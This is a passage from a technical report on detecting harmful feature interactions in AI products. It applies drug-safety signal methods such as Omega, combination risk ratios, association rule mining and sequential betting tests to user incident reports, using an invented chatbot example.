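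Regression also has the same problem as the multiplicative rule with pairs like cisapride and erythromycin, in which each drug already has a strong link to the outcome. VigiBase had 1,431 reports that listed both cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, and gemfibrozil, which lowers blood fats. Of these, 76% named rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, compared with 25% for cerivastatin only, 4% for gemfibrozil only and 0.1% for neither. Multiplying the shares would predict an impossible share of more than 1,000%. Multiplying the odds, as logistic regression does, predicts about 94%. The observed 76% is lower, so the model finds a strong negative interaction. Omega predicts 27%, which gives a score of 1.47 and a clear signal. The interaction is real, and the label already warned against the combination when cerivastatin first went on sale.

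#### Comparing the pair with the worse single exposure

The combination risk ratio divides the PRR for the pair by the larger of the PRRs for the two individual exposures, without fitting a model. For the chatbot, the PRR is 5.33 for the pair, 2.13 for the persona and 1.86 for memory, so the ratio is 5.33 / 2.13 = 2.5. To count as a signal, the pair must also meet the usual thresholds for the number of reports, PRR and chi-square.

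The threshold of 2 is sensible because two risks that merely add up can at most double the larger one. But the PRR for a single feature includes reports in which both features were on. If half the reports on one feature also involve the other, a harmful pair raises that feature's own PRR, and the combination risk ratio can hardly exceed 2, however strong the interaction. AI products often switch features on by default, so overlaps this large are likely.

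Noguchi, Aoyama and colleagues proposed the concomitant signal score, which accounts for chance. It divides the lower 95% limit of the pair's PRR by the larger of the upper limits for the two individual exposures. For the chatbot this is 3.71 / 2.63 = 1.4. A score above 1 means that the interval for the pair lies entirely above the intervals for both features. This rules out many chance results from small numbers of reports, but a threshold of 1 makes no allowance for the two features' separate harms adding together. With enough reports, two features that each cause some harm but do not interact will score above 1, because their combined harm is greater than the harm from either one.

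#### Shrinkage that learns from the database

Norén and colleagues set Omega's shrinkage to 0.5 by hand. The FDA uses the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, according to Noguchi and colleagues' 2019 review. This method uses the scores across the whole database to estimate how much shrinkage to apply. If most scores are close to "no effect", it shrinks a surprising score more. It can also divide the reports into groups, for example by age and sex, and calculate expected counts within each group, so that a feature popular among teenagers isn't wrongly linked to a complaint that teenagers make anyway.

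To look for an interaction, it predicts how many reports the three pairwise associations (each exposure with the outcome, and the exposures with each other) would produce together. For the chatbot, the prediction is about 19. Subtracting this from the shrunken count leaves an excess of roughly 11 reports, which an engineer may find easier to understand than a ratio. The prediction is higher than Omega's 14.4 because this model fits all the reports, including the 30 that may reflect an interaction. Norén and colleagues left those 30 out of Omega's prediction for that reason.

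The regression-adjusted version first calculates an expected count of cases by running a logistic regression on all the exposures in the reports. If a third feature caused the harm and people often used it with memory and the persona, the expected count would already include its effect. The method then multiplies that count by the larger of the two exposures' own ratios and compares the result with the observed count. It can also report combinations with unusually few cases, which for AI could mean that one feature protects against another. It has the same weakness as the combination risk ratio, because it uses only the worse exposure as a baseline and not the sum of the two.

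### How often the methods find a real interaction

Researchers can measure how often a method is right by testing it on simulated reports, because they decide which interactions exist. They can't do this with real reports because nobody knows the complete list of true interactions. Jung and Jung simulated a database with 10 million reports that mentioned neither drug, 100,000 that mentioned each drug without the other and 10,000 that mentioned both. They tested six methods, one of them with two thresholds, and ran every scenario 3,000 times.

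In the pure case, in which neither drug did harm alone and the pair made the outcome five times as common, the methods detected the interaction this often:

| Method | About 1.5 cases | About 6 cases | About 51 cases | False alarms at about 6 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | 9.0% | 58.1% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Chi-square above 2 | 20.5% | 58.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Chi-square above 2.6 | 11.2% | 43.6% | 100% | 0.2% |
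| Comparing lower limits of PRRs | 18.5% | 56.7% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Concomitant signal score | 1.3% | 50.6% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Additive test | 0.5% | 49.3% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Multiplicative test | 4.2% | 76.4% | 100% | 5.5% |

The last column comes from a separate scenario with no interaction, where Omega's false-alarm rate was 0.8% with about 1.5 cases and 0.1% with about 51 cases.

The number of cases matters far more than the method. With one or two cases, even the most sensitive method misses nearly four out of five strong interactions. With about 50, every method detects all of them. If a pair of AI features produced one case a week, the company would have slightly better than even odds of a signal after six weeks, and the product might have changed by then. The figures for the smallest counts are also too optimistic. To avoid zeros, Jung and Jung added one case to every simulated count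 for the pair, which raised the average in the first column from 0.5 to 1.5. In a real database, most pairs averaging 0.5 cases would have none.

Detection is harder when each drug is harmful on its own, because the expected count is higher. When each drug doubled the background risk and the pair again made the outcome five times as common, Omega detected only 29% of the interactions at about six cases. False alarms also became more frequent. When each drug made the outcome two and a half to three times as common and the two effects added up, Omega gave a false alarm in about 5% of simulations and the comparison of PRRs in 11% to 13%, except at the smallest counts. The higher rate for the comparison of PRRs is consistent with the weakness of any method that compares the pair with one drug at a time.

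Jung and Jung class one of their scenarios as having no interaction, but by Omega's rule it has one. They set the pair's risk at 0.08%, which is what multiplying the separate effects predicts. Omega adds the effects instead, which predicts only 0.061%. The alarms it raised in 18.8% of simulations were therefore correct detections rather than false alarms.

An earlier simulation by Gosho and colleagues focused on pairs with no more than two cases. Depending on the scenario, their chi-square measure detected between 9% and 29% of interactions, and Omega detected between 3% and 24%. False alarms ranged from 1% to 8% for chi-square and from 1% to 6% for Omega. The gain in detection is small and was reported by the group that proposed the measure, although Jung and Jung found a similar advantage at the lowest counts and none at six cases or more. An AI company would benefit much more from collecting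 more reports than from switching from Omega to chi-square.

### Why methods disagree on real reports

Honma, Onda and Masuyama (2024), in *Drug-drug interaction assessment based on a large-scale spontaneous reporting system*, used four methods to study methotrexate, an arthritis drug, in combination with common painkillers. They had 15,488 reports on arthritis patients who took methotrexate with acetaminophen (paracetamol), and 266 of these named renal failure. Omega's expected count was 255.28:

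| Method | Result | Signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | 0.06 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.23) | No |
| Additive model | 0.00 | No |
| Multiplicative model | 1.02 | Yes |
| Combination risk ratio | 1.02 | No |

The excess is 11 reports, but a count of about 255 would vary by around 16 through chance alone. The multiplicative model flagged the pair only because Honma and colleagues counted any value above 1 as a signal, without testing whether it could be chance. This kind of disagreement between methods comes from their thresholds, not from biology. Honma and colleagues' discussion says that no method flagged the pair, which contradicts their table.

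Another pair in the same study shows the opposite error. Of 219 reports on methotrexate with the painkiller ketorolac, 39 named thrombocytopenia, a shortage of the blood cells that stop bleeding. That is 19 times Omega's expected count of 2.01. Omega, the additive model and the multiplicative model all gave strong signals, but the combination risk ratio was 1.84, too low for a signal. Judging from the figures, about half the reports on ketorolac also listed methotrexate, so the pair's reports had raised ketorolac's own ratio almost as much as the pair's. Features that are on by default would create the same overlap in AI reports.

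Sometimes the methods disagree because they use different rules for combining risks. Jung and Jung tried all six methods on Korean reports of QT prolongation, an abnormal heart rhythm, in patients who took domperidone, a stomach drug, with amiodarone, a heart drug. This interaction is well established. Four of the 18 reports on the pair listed QT prolongation. Omega's expected count was 0.3, and every method except the multiplicative test gave a signal. Each drug had a raised rate of QT prolongation on its own, so multiplying the risks predicts about 1.5 cases, and four cases are not significantly more than that (P = 0.185).

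No method found the known interaction between potassium chloride and spironolactone, which together can cause dangerously high potassium. High potassium appeared in 5% of reports listing both drugs and in 10% of those listing spironolactone without potassium chloride. A likely reason for the lower share is that doctors give potassium chloride to patients who already have too little potassium. Jung and Jung suggest instead that doctors avoid the combination, which leaves few cases, but that doesn't explain why the share is lower.

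Noguchi, Yoshizawa and colleagues compared Omega's 712 signals among the 3,924 Japanese pairs with those from three simple rules based on the reporting odds ratio. The loosest rule required only that the pair's ratio be higher than both single-drug ratios and that its lower confidence limit exceed 1. It flagged 2,112 pairs, more than half. The strictest rule, which required the confidence intervals not to overlap, flagged 637, but only 392 of those were also among Omega's signals. The strictest rule also couldn't score 1,160 pairs because their tables contained a zero. When the researchers added 0.5 to each cell, it flagged 1,239 pairs. A rule whose output nearly doubles after such a minor correction isn't stable enough for routine use, and the researchers recommend Omega instead.

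Noguchi, Aoyama and colleagues compared the accuracy of the methods on these pairs. They had no list of true interactions, so they measured accuracy as agreement with the additive, multiplicative and chi-square methods. Among pairs with at least three reports, Omega was 88% accurate by this measure, the concomitant signal score 82% and the combination risk ratio 75%. Omega had an unfair advantage because it shares its expected count with the chi-square method.

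### Requiring several methods to agree

Because of these differences, some researchers accept only the signals on which every method agrees. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse Event Reporting Patterns Associated with Concomitant Use*, applied five methods to 366 outcomes reported with two classes of anti-nausea drug. They kept 49, after also removing outcomes unlikely to be drug effects. *Assessing the risk of adverse drug events from combining aromatase inhibitors* required four methods to agree and kept 51 outcomes. The paper justifies this strict rule as a way to set priorities, because other drugs, disease severity and reporting habits are especially likely to distort interaction signals.

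Jung and Jung's simulations show what strictness costs. The least sensitive method sets a ceiling for the rule in the aromatase inhibitor study (Omega, chi-square, additive and multiplicative):

| Risk with neither drug, first only, second only, both | Cases | Omega alone | All four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.05% | 6 | 58% | 49% at most |
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.5% | 51 | 99% | 41% at most |
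| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% | 81 | 100% | 3% at most |

Requiring both tests to agree makes detection somewhat harder in the pure case and much harder when both exposures are harmful separately. In the last row, more data wouldn't help, because the pair's risk exactly matches the multiplicative prediction (0.2 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 0.8) and the multiplicative test would flag it only by chance. Yet adding the separate effects predicts a risk of only 0.5%, so three in every eight cases are in excess of the additive prediction. Requiring agreement therefore means using the multiplicative rule whenever both exposures do harm, whether or not the researcher intended to.

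Requiring agreement between methods reduces false alarms. When both drugs did harm and their effects added up, Omega gave a false alarm in up to 5.5% of simulations and the multiplicative test in almost none, so requiring both to give a signal would have removed nearly all of the false alarms. In the pure case, it would have helped little because Omega's rate was already below 1%. Agreement also doesn't reduce the distortions it was meant to guard against in the aromatase inhibitor study, because other drugs and reporting habits affect the table that all four methods use.

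Agreement between methods can also look stronger than it is. In the aromatase inhibitor study, all four methods flagged fluid around the lungs, but the multiplicative ratio was only 1.02. The combination had 518 such reports, and chance alone would typically move a count of that size by about 4%, so a 2% excess adds nothing to the other three results.

Other recent drug studies are more lenient. *Exploratory assessment of bleeding risk associated with concurrent use of Anti-VEGF agents* relies on Omega's lower limit alone. *A multi-database pharmacovigilance study reveals distinctive immunosuppressive and opportunistic infection disproportionality signals* requires a signal from Omega and from at least one of the PRR and the reporting odds ratio, with a minimum of three reports. The extra condition rarely changes the result, because the PRR and the odds ratio only test whether the outcome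 is more common with the pair than in other reports, and a pair with significantly more cases than Omega predicts will nearly always meet that condition. The minimum of three reports has more effect, because it excludes the two-report signals that the shortcut lets through.

An AI company should probably choose one measure in advance for raising signals, with Omega as the default, and use the others to interpret them. If a pair with many cases passes the Omega threshold but its harm rate is no higher than the multiplicative prediction, both features probably do harm on their own, and engineers should examine each feature separately as well as the combination. If the rate exceeds both Omega's prediction and the multiplicative one by a similar amount, at least one feature is probably close to harmless alone, and tests that switch on one feature at a time may miss the fault.

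## Searching many combinations as reports arrive

The chatbot company suspected memory and the companion persona before it calculated anything. A company with no such suspicion has to test every pair. If its reports record 200 different exposures, there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 sets of three. For a single outcome, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 995 pairs even if no two exposures interacted. If 20 pairs did interact and the test caught them all, about one in 50 flagged pairs would actually interact.

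Omega often has a lower false-alarm rate than that. At the 0.7% that Jung and Jung found in one scenario, a full search would still produce about 139 false pairs per outcome. The company would also repeat the search every week or month, and each repeat could produce more false signals by chance.

### Correcting for the number of pairs

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 19,900 pairs, a 5% error rate becomes 0.00025% per pair. The chatbot's pair had 30 reports of dependence against an expected 12. If the expected count is exact, chance would produce 30 or more reports about nine times in a million. That is very strong evidence for a pair chosen in advance. But if all 19,900 pairs had the same expected count, about one search in six would find at least one pair with 30 or more reports by chance. The pair would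 need 32 reports to meet the corrected threshold. With 30, it would pass only if the company had tested no more than about 5,800 pairs.

Drug safety databases have the same problem with single drugs. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) warns that calculating a PRR or reporting odds ratio separately for each drug and outcome can inflate the false discovery rate, the share of signals that are false. It describes a likelihood ratio test that sets its threshold by simulation. The simulation generates many artificial sets of reports in which the drug is not associated with any outcome, and records the highest score in each set. The threshold is the score that only 5% of those maximums exceed, so it accounts for testing all the outcomes at once.

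An analyst can also control the false discovery rate and accept, say, one false signal in ten. That seems reasonable if a signal only prompts an engineer to read some reports, but the stricter Bonferroni correction is safer if a signal automatically switches off a feature.

### Testing fewer pairs

The easiest way to shorten the list is to require a minimum number of reports. Suppose a company has 10,000 reports and 200 exposures. Twenty exposures are common, each appearing in 10% of the reports, and the other 180 appear in 0.2% each. If they occur independently, the pairs divide up like this:

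| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Reports on each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both common | 190 | 100 |
| One common, one rare | 3,600 | 2 |
| Both rare | 16,110 | 0.04 |

Requiring at least 20 reports per pair would leave the 190 common pairs, plus any pairs of rarer exposures that people tend to use together. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the 190 pairs would produce about 10 false alarms instead of 995. The company would lose little, because no statistical method can learn much from two reports. Somebody should still read every report of severe harm, since a rare pair could be the most dangerous.

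The minimum should apply to all reports on the pair, not just those that name the outcome. If an analyst keeps only the pairs with many cases of harm and then corrects only for the number of pairs left, the correction is too weak, because pairs that had many cases by chance were more likely to be kept.

#### Association rule mining

With larger combinations, even counting becomes difficult. Harpaz, Chase and Friedman (2010) calculated in *Mining multi-item drug adverse effect associations in spontaneous reporting systems* that 10,000 drugs and outcomes would give roughly 10²⁰ combinations of two drugs and three outcomes. They used association rule mining, a family of methods for finding items that often occur together in large databases. Its best-known algorithm, Apriori, relies on the fact that a combination can't occur more often than any of its parts. If ten reports list both aspirin and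 metformin, at most ten can list aspirin, metformin and headache.

Apriori therefore starts with single exposures and works up to larger combinations. Suppose a company wants to find every combination that appears in at least three reports of a data leak. It first counts single exposures and finds that 40 of the 200 meet this minimum. It then counts only the 780 pairs of those 40, and it counts a set of three only if all three of its pairs meet the minimum. The search still finds every combination that appears in at least three reports.

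Harpaz and colleagues applied this method to 162,744 FDA reports from 2008, each involving a serious outcome and more than one drug. They kept a combination only if it appeared in at least 50 reports and at least twice as often as expected if the drugs and outcomes were unrelated. A full run took about four hours on an ordinary desktop computer and found 1,167 associations with three or more items. A clinical expert reviewed a random sample of 100.

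Only 4% of the sample involved drugs known to interact, while 78% involved drugs that doctors usually prescribe together or for the same condition. This is probably mainly because the score measures whether an outcome is unusually common with a set of drugs, so two drugs that each cause nausea can score highly without interacting. Requiring a high minimum number of reports didn't keep out bad data either. The top-scoring association had 52 reports, but they were so alike that Harpaz and colleagues suspected duplicates. An AI company could use Apriori to list the combinations worth scoring, and then score them with Omega.

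The shortcut works for counts but not for ratios. A company that searched only features with a PRR of at least 2 would miss the pure case, in which two features are harmless separately and have individual ratios of only 1.45 and 1.56.

Noguchi, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *A New Search Method Using Association Rule Mining for Drug-Drug Interaction*, proposed association rules because there seemed to be too many drug combinations to search fully with the usual measures. However, they calculated every combination to compare accuracy, so they didn't establish how much time their version saves. Computing time is hardly an obstacle for the 19,900 pairs in an AI product, but the savings matter for sets of three or more.

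#### Prior knowledge and grouping

Some pairs can't occur. If 40 of the 200 exposures are builds of the product and each report involves only one build, 780 pairs are impossible. Knowing how the product works can rule out many more. After a release with three new components, only 594 pairs include at least one of them. Testing these pairs daily and the rest monthly would concentrate the search where a new fault is most likely. The monthly search is still necessary because a change in how people use the product can make an old pair dangerous.

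Grouping exposures shortens the list and gives each test more data. The FDA reports in Harpaz and colleagues' study contained 24,641 drug names, including several dozen versions of the diabetes drug Avandia, and converting them to generic names left 7,094. Merging different spellings of a name loses nothing, but a group of different products can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose a company treats ten equally popular search tools as one exposure, and only one of them makes an outcome six times as common when memory is on. The ratio for the group would be 1.5.

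A drug class can also be tested without merging its members. Tan and colleagues describe an extension of the likelihood ratio test that scores each drug in a class separately, takes the highest score, and compares it with the highest scores in simulated data. An AI company could do the same for a family of tools, which would give it one error rate for the whole family and still show which tool produced the signal.

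### How far beyond pairs to look

The number of combinations grows quickly with their size, while the evidence for each one shrinks. Suppose a company has 100,000 reports, each exposure appears in 10% of them independently of the others, and 0.5% of reports name the outcome:

| Exposures in the combination | Combinations of 200 exposures | Reports on each | Expected cases of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
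| 2 | 19,900 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,313,400 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 64,684,950 | 10 | 0.05 |

A search limited to pairs would miss more if real failures often need three or more conditions. Between 1999 and 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied how many conditions it takes to cause failures in ordinary software. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives one of NIST's examples, taken from medical device recalls, in which a device failed only if its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Someone who tested each setting separately could easily miss the fault.

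NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most failures, progressively fewer failures involved three or more factors, and all or nearly all involved no more than six. Testing every pair of settings is therefore useful but not sufficient. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites investigations in which pairwise testing could have found between 50% and 97% of faults.

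These figures come from faults that somebody had found and explained. A failure that needed ten conditions might never have occurred during testing, or might have gone unexplained. An archived NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence from its six studies "certainly not conclusive".

Software testers use this pattern to design covering arrays, short lists of tests that together include every combination up to a chosen size. Each test sets all the factors at once, so it covers many combinations. NIST reports that in several studies, covering all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing did. Analysts of incident reports can't arrange their data this way, because users decide which features to combine.

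#### Whether the pattern holds for language models

Testers have begun to use these methods on language models, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). For example, *STELLAR* (2026) includes tests based on four-way combinations of features as a baseline for language-model applications. But *TestifAI* (2026) states that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors, and there is no equivalent of NIST's failure studies for deployed language models.

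The nearest evidence comes from *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which tested four small models that answer questions about pictures. The study altered the picture in 20 ways, such as blurring it slightly, and the wording of the question in another 20, such as adding typing errors, then tried all 400 pairs of one picture change and one wording change. One model correctly answered "black" when only the picture was blurred or only the question contained misread characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were present.

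For the two Qwen models in the study, 26% and 29% of the questions answered correctly under all 40 single changes failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combination tests failed. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% recurred, so most weren't random. Each question was tested with 400 combinations but only 40 single changes, which accounts for part of the difference. Still, each counted failure needed both changes, because the model had answered correctly with either one alone.

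The study also tested how well pairwise coverage works. Wan and Wang described each combination by four factors: the type and strength of the picture change, and the type and strength of the wording change. A covering array of 25 tests included every pair of values but found only 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions. Many failures depended on a particular type and strength of both changes, so they involved all four factors. They also depended on the question, which wasn't one of the factors. This is the main reason to doubt that NIST's pattern applies to language models, since almost any detail of a conversation can affect a model's answer, whereas a program has a finite list of settings.

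Other models' failures were a better guide. Testing the 25 combinations that had most often caused failures in the other three models found about 80% of the vulnerable questions. This suggests an AI company should keep a list of combinations that caused harm in earlier versions and test those first after each release. However, the largest model in the study had only 8 billion parameters, and bigger models may behave differently.

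#### Building up from pairs

A company could search all pairs and then extend only the suspicious ones. If it flagged 50 pairs and added each of the other 198 exposures to every pair, it would test at most 9,900 sets of three instead of 1.3 million. This works only if a harmful set of three also makes its pairs look suspicious.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) masked different words or image parts in models' inputs and measured how the outputs changed. When they removed one feature at a time from the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the smaller sets that remained were also among the strongest. This is encouraging, but it comes from 20 examples of two tasks, with small models.

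Their experiments also had an advantage over reports because they masked each feature about half the time, whereas users may rarely combine the features that matter. In the pure case, the share of harmful outcomes is 3% with both features on and 0.5% otherwise. If an experimenter switched each feature on at random half the time, the share would be 1.75% with feature A on and 0.5% with it off, a ratio of 3.5. In the reports, the ratio for A is only 1.45 because few people who use A also use B.

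The same dilution affects sets of three. Suppose three exposures together make an outcome 11 times as common and are otherwise harmless. If each appears in 20% of reports, independently of the others, the outcome will be 3 times as common with any pair, which should be enough to notice. If each appears in only 2%, it will be 1.2 times as common. It is probably best to search all pairs, extend the suspicious ones to larger sets, and add any larger sets that engineers have reason to fear. The combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out should be included whatever the pairs show.

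### The cost of looking every week

Most statistical tests assume that the analyst checks the data only once, but a company that receives reports every day won't wait a year to check them. If it applies a test with a 5% false alarm rate to the accumulated data after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%, and it continues to rise with every further check.

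Clinical trials usually handle repeated testing by planning a few interim analyses and using a stricter threshold at each. Newer methods let the analyst check the results after every observation and stop at any time. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares the two approaches in simulations. The difference in their power to detect an effect depended on the monitoring schedule and reversed when monitoring was continuous. Reports on an AI product arrive continuously and without a planned end, which favours the newer methods.

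#### A bet against chance

Some of the researchers who later proposed aggregated individual reporting had already developed a test of this kind in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025). The test checks whether a group files a larger share of the reports than expected from its share of users. The group can be any set of people, such as those who received a certain batch of a medicine, so it could also be everyone who uses a certain pair of features.

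The null hypothesis is that the group's true share of reports is no higher than the benchmark β*u*, where *u* is the group's share of users and β is the over-representation that would cause concern. If the group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the benchmark is 20% of reports.

The test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the next report will come from the group. The size of the bet is λ, which lies between 0 and 1. The test keeps a running total, ω, which is the natural logarithm of the gambler's money and therefore starts at 0. After each report it changes as follows:

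If the report comes from the group: add ln(1 + λ(1 − β*u*))

If it does not: add ln(1 − λβ*u*)

With a benchmark of 20% and λ = 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler has no expected profit. If half the reports come from the group, ω rises by an average of 0.116 per report and the money grows quickly.

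The bet λ starts at 0, and an algorithm adjusts it after each report. The bet rises when the group keeps appearing more often than the benchmark, and falls when it doesn't. The algorithm must set each bet before the next report arrives.

A gambler who has no advantage is unlikely ever to become rich. A theorem called Ville's inequality makes this precise. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that one dollar ever grows to 1/α dollars is at most α, however long the game lasts. The analyst can therefore look after every report without increasing the error rate. To test many groups, Dai and colleagues run a separate game for each and apply the Bonferroni correction, which gives this threshold:

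Flag the group when ω ≥ ln(number of groups / α)

At an error rate of α = 0.1, the threshold depends on the number of groups like this:

| Groups tested | Calculation | Threshold for ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln(1 / 0.1) | 2.3 |
| 29 | ln(29 / 0.1) | 5.7 |
| 19,900 | ln(19,900 / 0.1) | 12.2 |
| 1,313,400 | ln(1,313,400 / 0.1) | 16.4 |

The threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of groups tested, so the number of reports needed rises slowly. At an average gain of 0.116 per report, ω reaches 5.7 after about 49 reports and 12.2 after about 106. The company can therefore test nearly 700 times as many groups with roughly twice as many reports. The chance that it will ever flag any group wrongly is at most 10%, whereas a single uncorrected search would flag 995 pairs wrongly.

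If two groups are equally over-represented, the test tends to flag the larger one first, which is a disadvantage for combinations because they are always rarer than the features they consist of. Since λ can't exceed 1, one report can at most double the gambler's money, which adds less than 0.7 to ω. A group therefore needs at least nine reports of its own to reach 5.7 and at least 18 to reach 12.2.

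### Young men and myocarditis

Dai and colleagues tested their method on the VAERS reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and processed the reports in the order they arrived. Besides the betting test, they tried two versions of a simpler test that counts each group's reports and flags a group when the count is too far above the benchmark. The cautious version has a guaranteed error rate for any number of reports. The quick version relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large numbers of reports, so they didn't use it to flag anything before the 25th report.

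All the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after this many reports in 2021:

| β | Quick counting test | Cautious counting test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 74 (31 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |

The tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 next, between 8 May and 6 June, depending on the test and β. Regulators did not authorise the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until 10 May. To check that the order of the reports hadn't produced the result, Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times and used a β of 2. Within 100 reports, the quick test had flagged a group in every shuffle, the betting test in about 80 shuffles and the cautious test in about 20.

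This is strong evidence that the method can find a large disparity from few reports, but weaker evidence that anyone would have acted sooner, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis and compare ages and sexes. A company searching for an unknown harm would have to test many outcomes. With 50 outcomes and 19,900 pairs, the threshold would rise to 16.1.

A second experiment used American mortgage applications, with smaller disparities and 115 groups. Dai and colleagues simulated complaints from rejected applicants, including some whose finances were poor enough to justify rejection, and looked for groups in which financially healthy applicants were rejected unusually often. In the scenario where healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports with β at 1.2 and more than 16,000 with β at 1.8. A low β is therefore a sensible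 starting point. The analyst can rerun the test on the same reports with higher values to see how severe the disparity is, without invalidating the error rate.

The mortgage experiment also shows that the quick test can flag groups with little excess risk. In one scenario, applicants with the worst finances complained most. With β at 1.6, the quick test needed an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average true risk just 5% above normal. The betting test took 1,688 reports and flagged groups whose risk was 71% above normal.

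### When some groups report more readily

A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it complains more. Dai and colleagues work out how much over-reporting a result can withstand. For any group,

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the number of reports per harmed person in the group, divided by the same figure for everyone. If the left side is at least β and relative reporting is no more than *b*, then

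relative risk ≥ β / *b*

In their example, the test shows that a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users. If the group reports at most 25% more readily than average, its true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

The analyst has to supply *b*, because it can't be estimated from the reports. For AI products it could be large. People who switch on experimental features often do so because they enjoy testing software, and they may report every fault they see. If they report three times as readily as other users, a β of 2 guarantees only that their relative risk is at least 0.67, which doesn't show that they suffer more harm than average. Disproportionality analysis works better for people who complain more about everything, because their reporting rate cancels out.

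### Adapting the test to interactions

Dai and colleagues designed their test to find groups that suffer disproportionate harm, not to find interactions. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users have neither memory nor the persona on, 15% have only memory, 10% have only the persona and 5% have both. Compared with users who have neither, the risk of dependence is three times as high with memory and four times as high with the persona. If these effects merely add up, the risk with both is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 times as high. The pair's share of the reports would then be

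(5 × 6) / (70 × 1 + 15 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 6) = 30 / 185 = 16.2%

That is more than three times the pair's 5% share of users. With β at 2, the test would eventually flag the pair even though there is no interaction.

The company could solve this by replacing the benchmark β*u* with the share that the no-interaction rule predicts, here 16.2%, and leaving the rest of the test unchanged. This adaptation isn't in Dai and colleagues' paper. If the true risk with both features were 12 times the background instead of six, the pair would supply 27.9% of the reports. With the best choice of λ, ω would reach 12.2 after about 280 reports. The error rate holds only if the benchmark is correct, so the company should estimate the separate effects from earlier reports and use the upper end of the estimate.

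Both versions require the share of users who have each combination. The American vaccination data gave shares for each age band and each sex but not for the two together, so Dai and colleagues multiplied them. This is reasonable for age and sex, which are nearly independent, but it can be badly wrong for software features. If 20% of users have memory on and 10% have the persona, multiplying gives 2% with both. But if the persona switches memory on automatically, the true figure is 10%. Even if the features were harmless, those users would supply 10% of the reports, five times the expected share, and the original test with β at 2 would wrongly flag the combination after about 400 reports. A developer can count the users directly, but an outside organisation would have to get the figure from the developer.

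Another adaptation uses Omega's comparison, so it does not need user shares. The company looks only at reports from people with both features on and bets that the next one will name dependence. The benchmark is Omega's expected share of such reports naming dependence, which was 1.198% in the original chatbot example. Using only these reports also removes the effect of users who complain more about everything.

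If the true share is 3%, the best bet gains about 0.0097 per report. That bet has a λ of about 1.5, so the company would have to raise the limit of 1. Raising it is valid as long as a losing bet can't lose all the gambler's money. The threshold for all 19,900 pairs is 12.2, and the test would need about 1,260 reports with both features on to reach it, of which about 38 would name dependence. If the company tested only the 594 pairs that include a new component, the threshold would fall to 8.7 and the test would need about 900 reports, of which about 27 would name dependence.

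## Errors that create or hide combination signals

Corrections for testing many pairs address only errors due to chance. They don't help if reports leave out an exposure, if some users complain more readily than others, or if the same complaint is recorded more than once. Collecting more reports doesn't fix these errors either, so a large database can produce a wrong estimate with a narrow confidence interval.

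At the invented chatbot company, 30 of the 1,000 reports with both memory and the companion persona on mentioned emotional dependence. The additive rule predicted about 12, and Omega's lower limit was 0.77, which is a clear signal.

### Exposures that nobody recorded

When a reporter leaves out one of two drugs, the case moves to the row for the other drug alone. Noguchi and colleagues call this a serious problem, because it lowers the count for the pair and raises the count for a single drug. The observed number therefore falls faster than the expected one. Suppose users leave the persona out of some of the 1,000 reports, whatever they are complaining about:

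| Reports that omit the persona | Reports left on the pair | Cases left | Expected count | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30 | 12.0 | 0.77 |
| Half | 500 | 15 | 6.5 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 200 | 6 | 2.7 | −0.14 |

At 80% the signal is lost, although the remaining cases are still more than twice the expected number.

Selective omission weakens the signal more. People attached to an artificial companion may be embarrassed to mention it. If half the dependence reports omitted the persona and reports of all other complaints included it, the pair would have 15 cases in 985 reports, with an expected count of 13.2 and a lower limit of −0.56.

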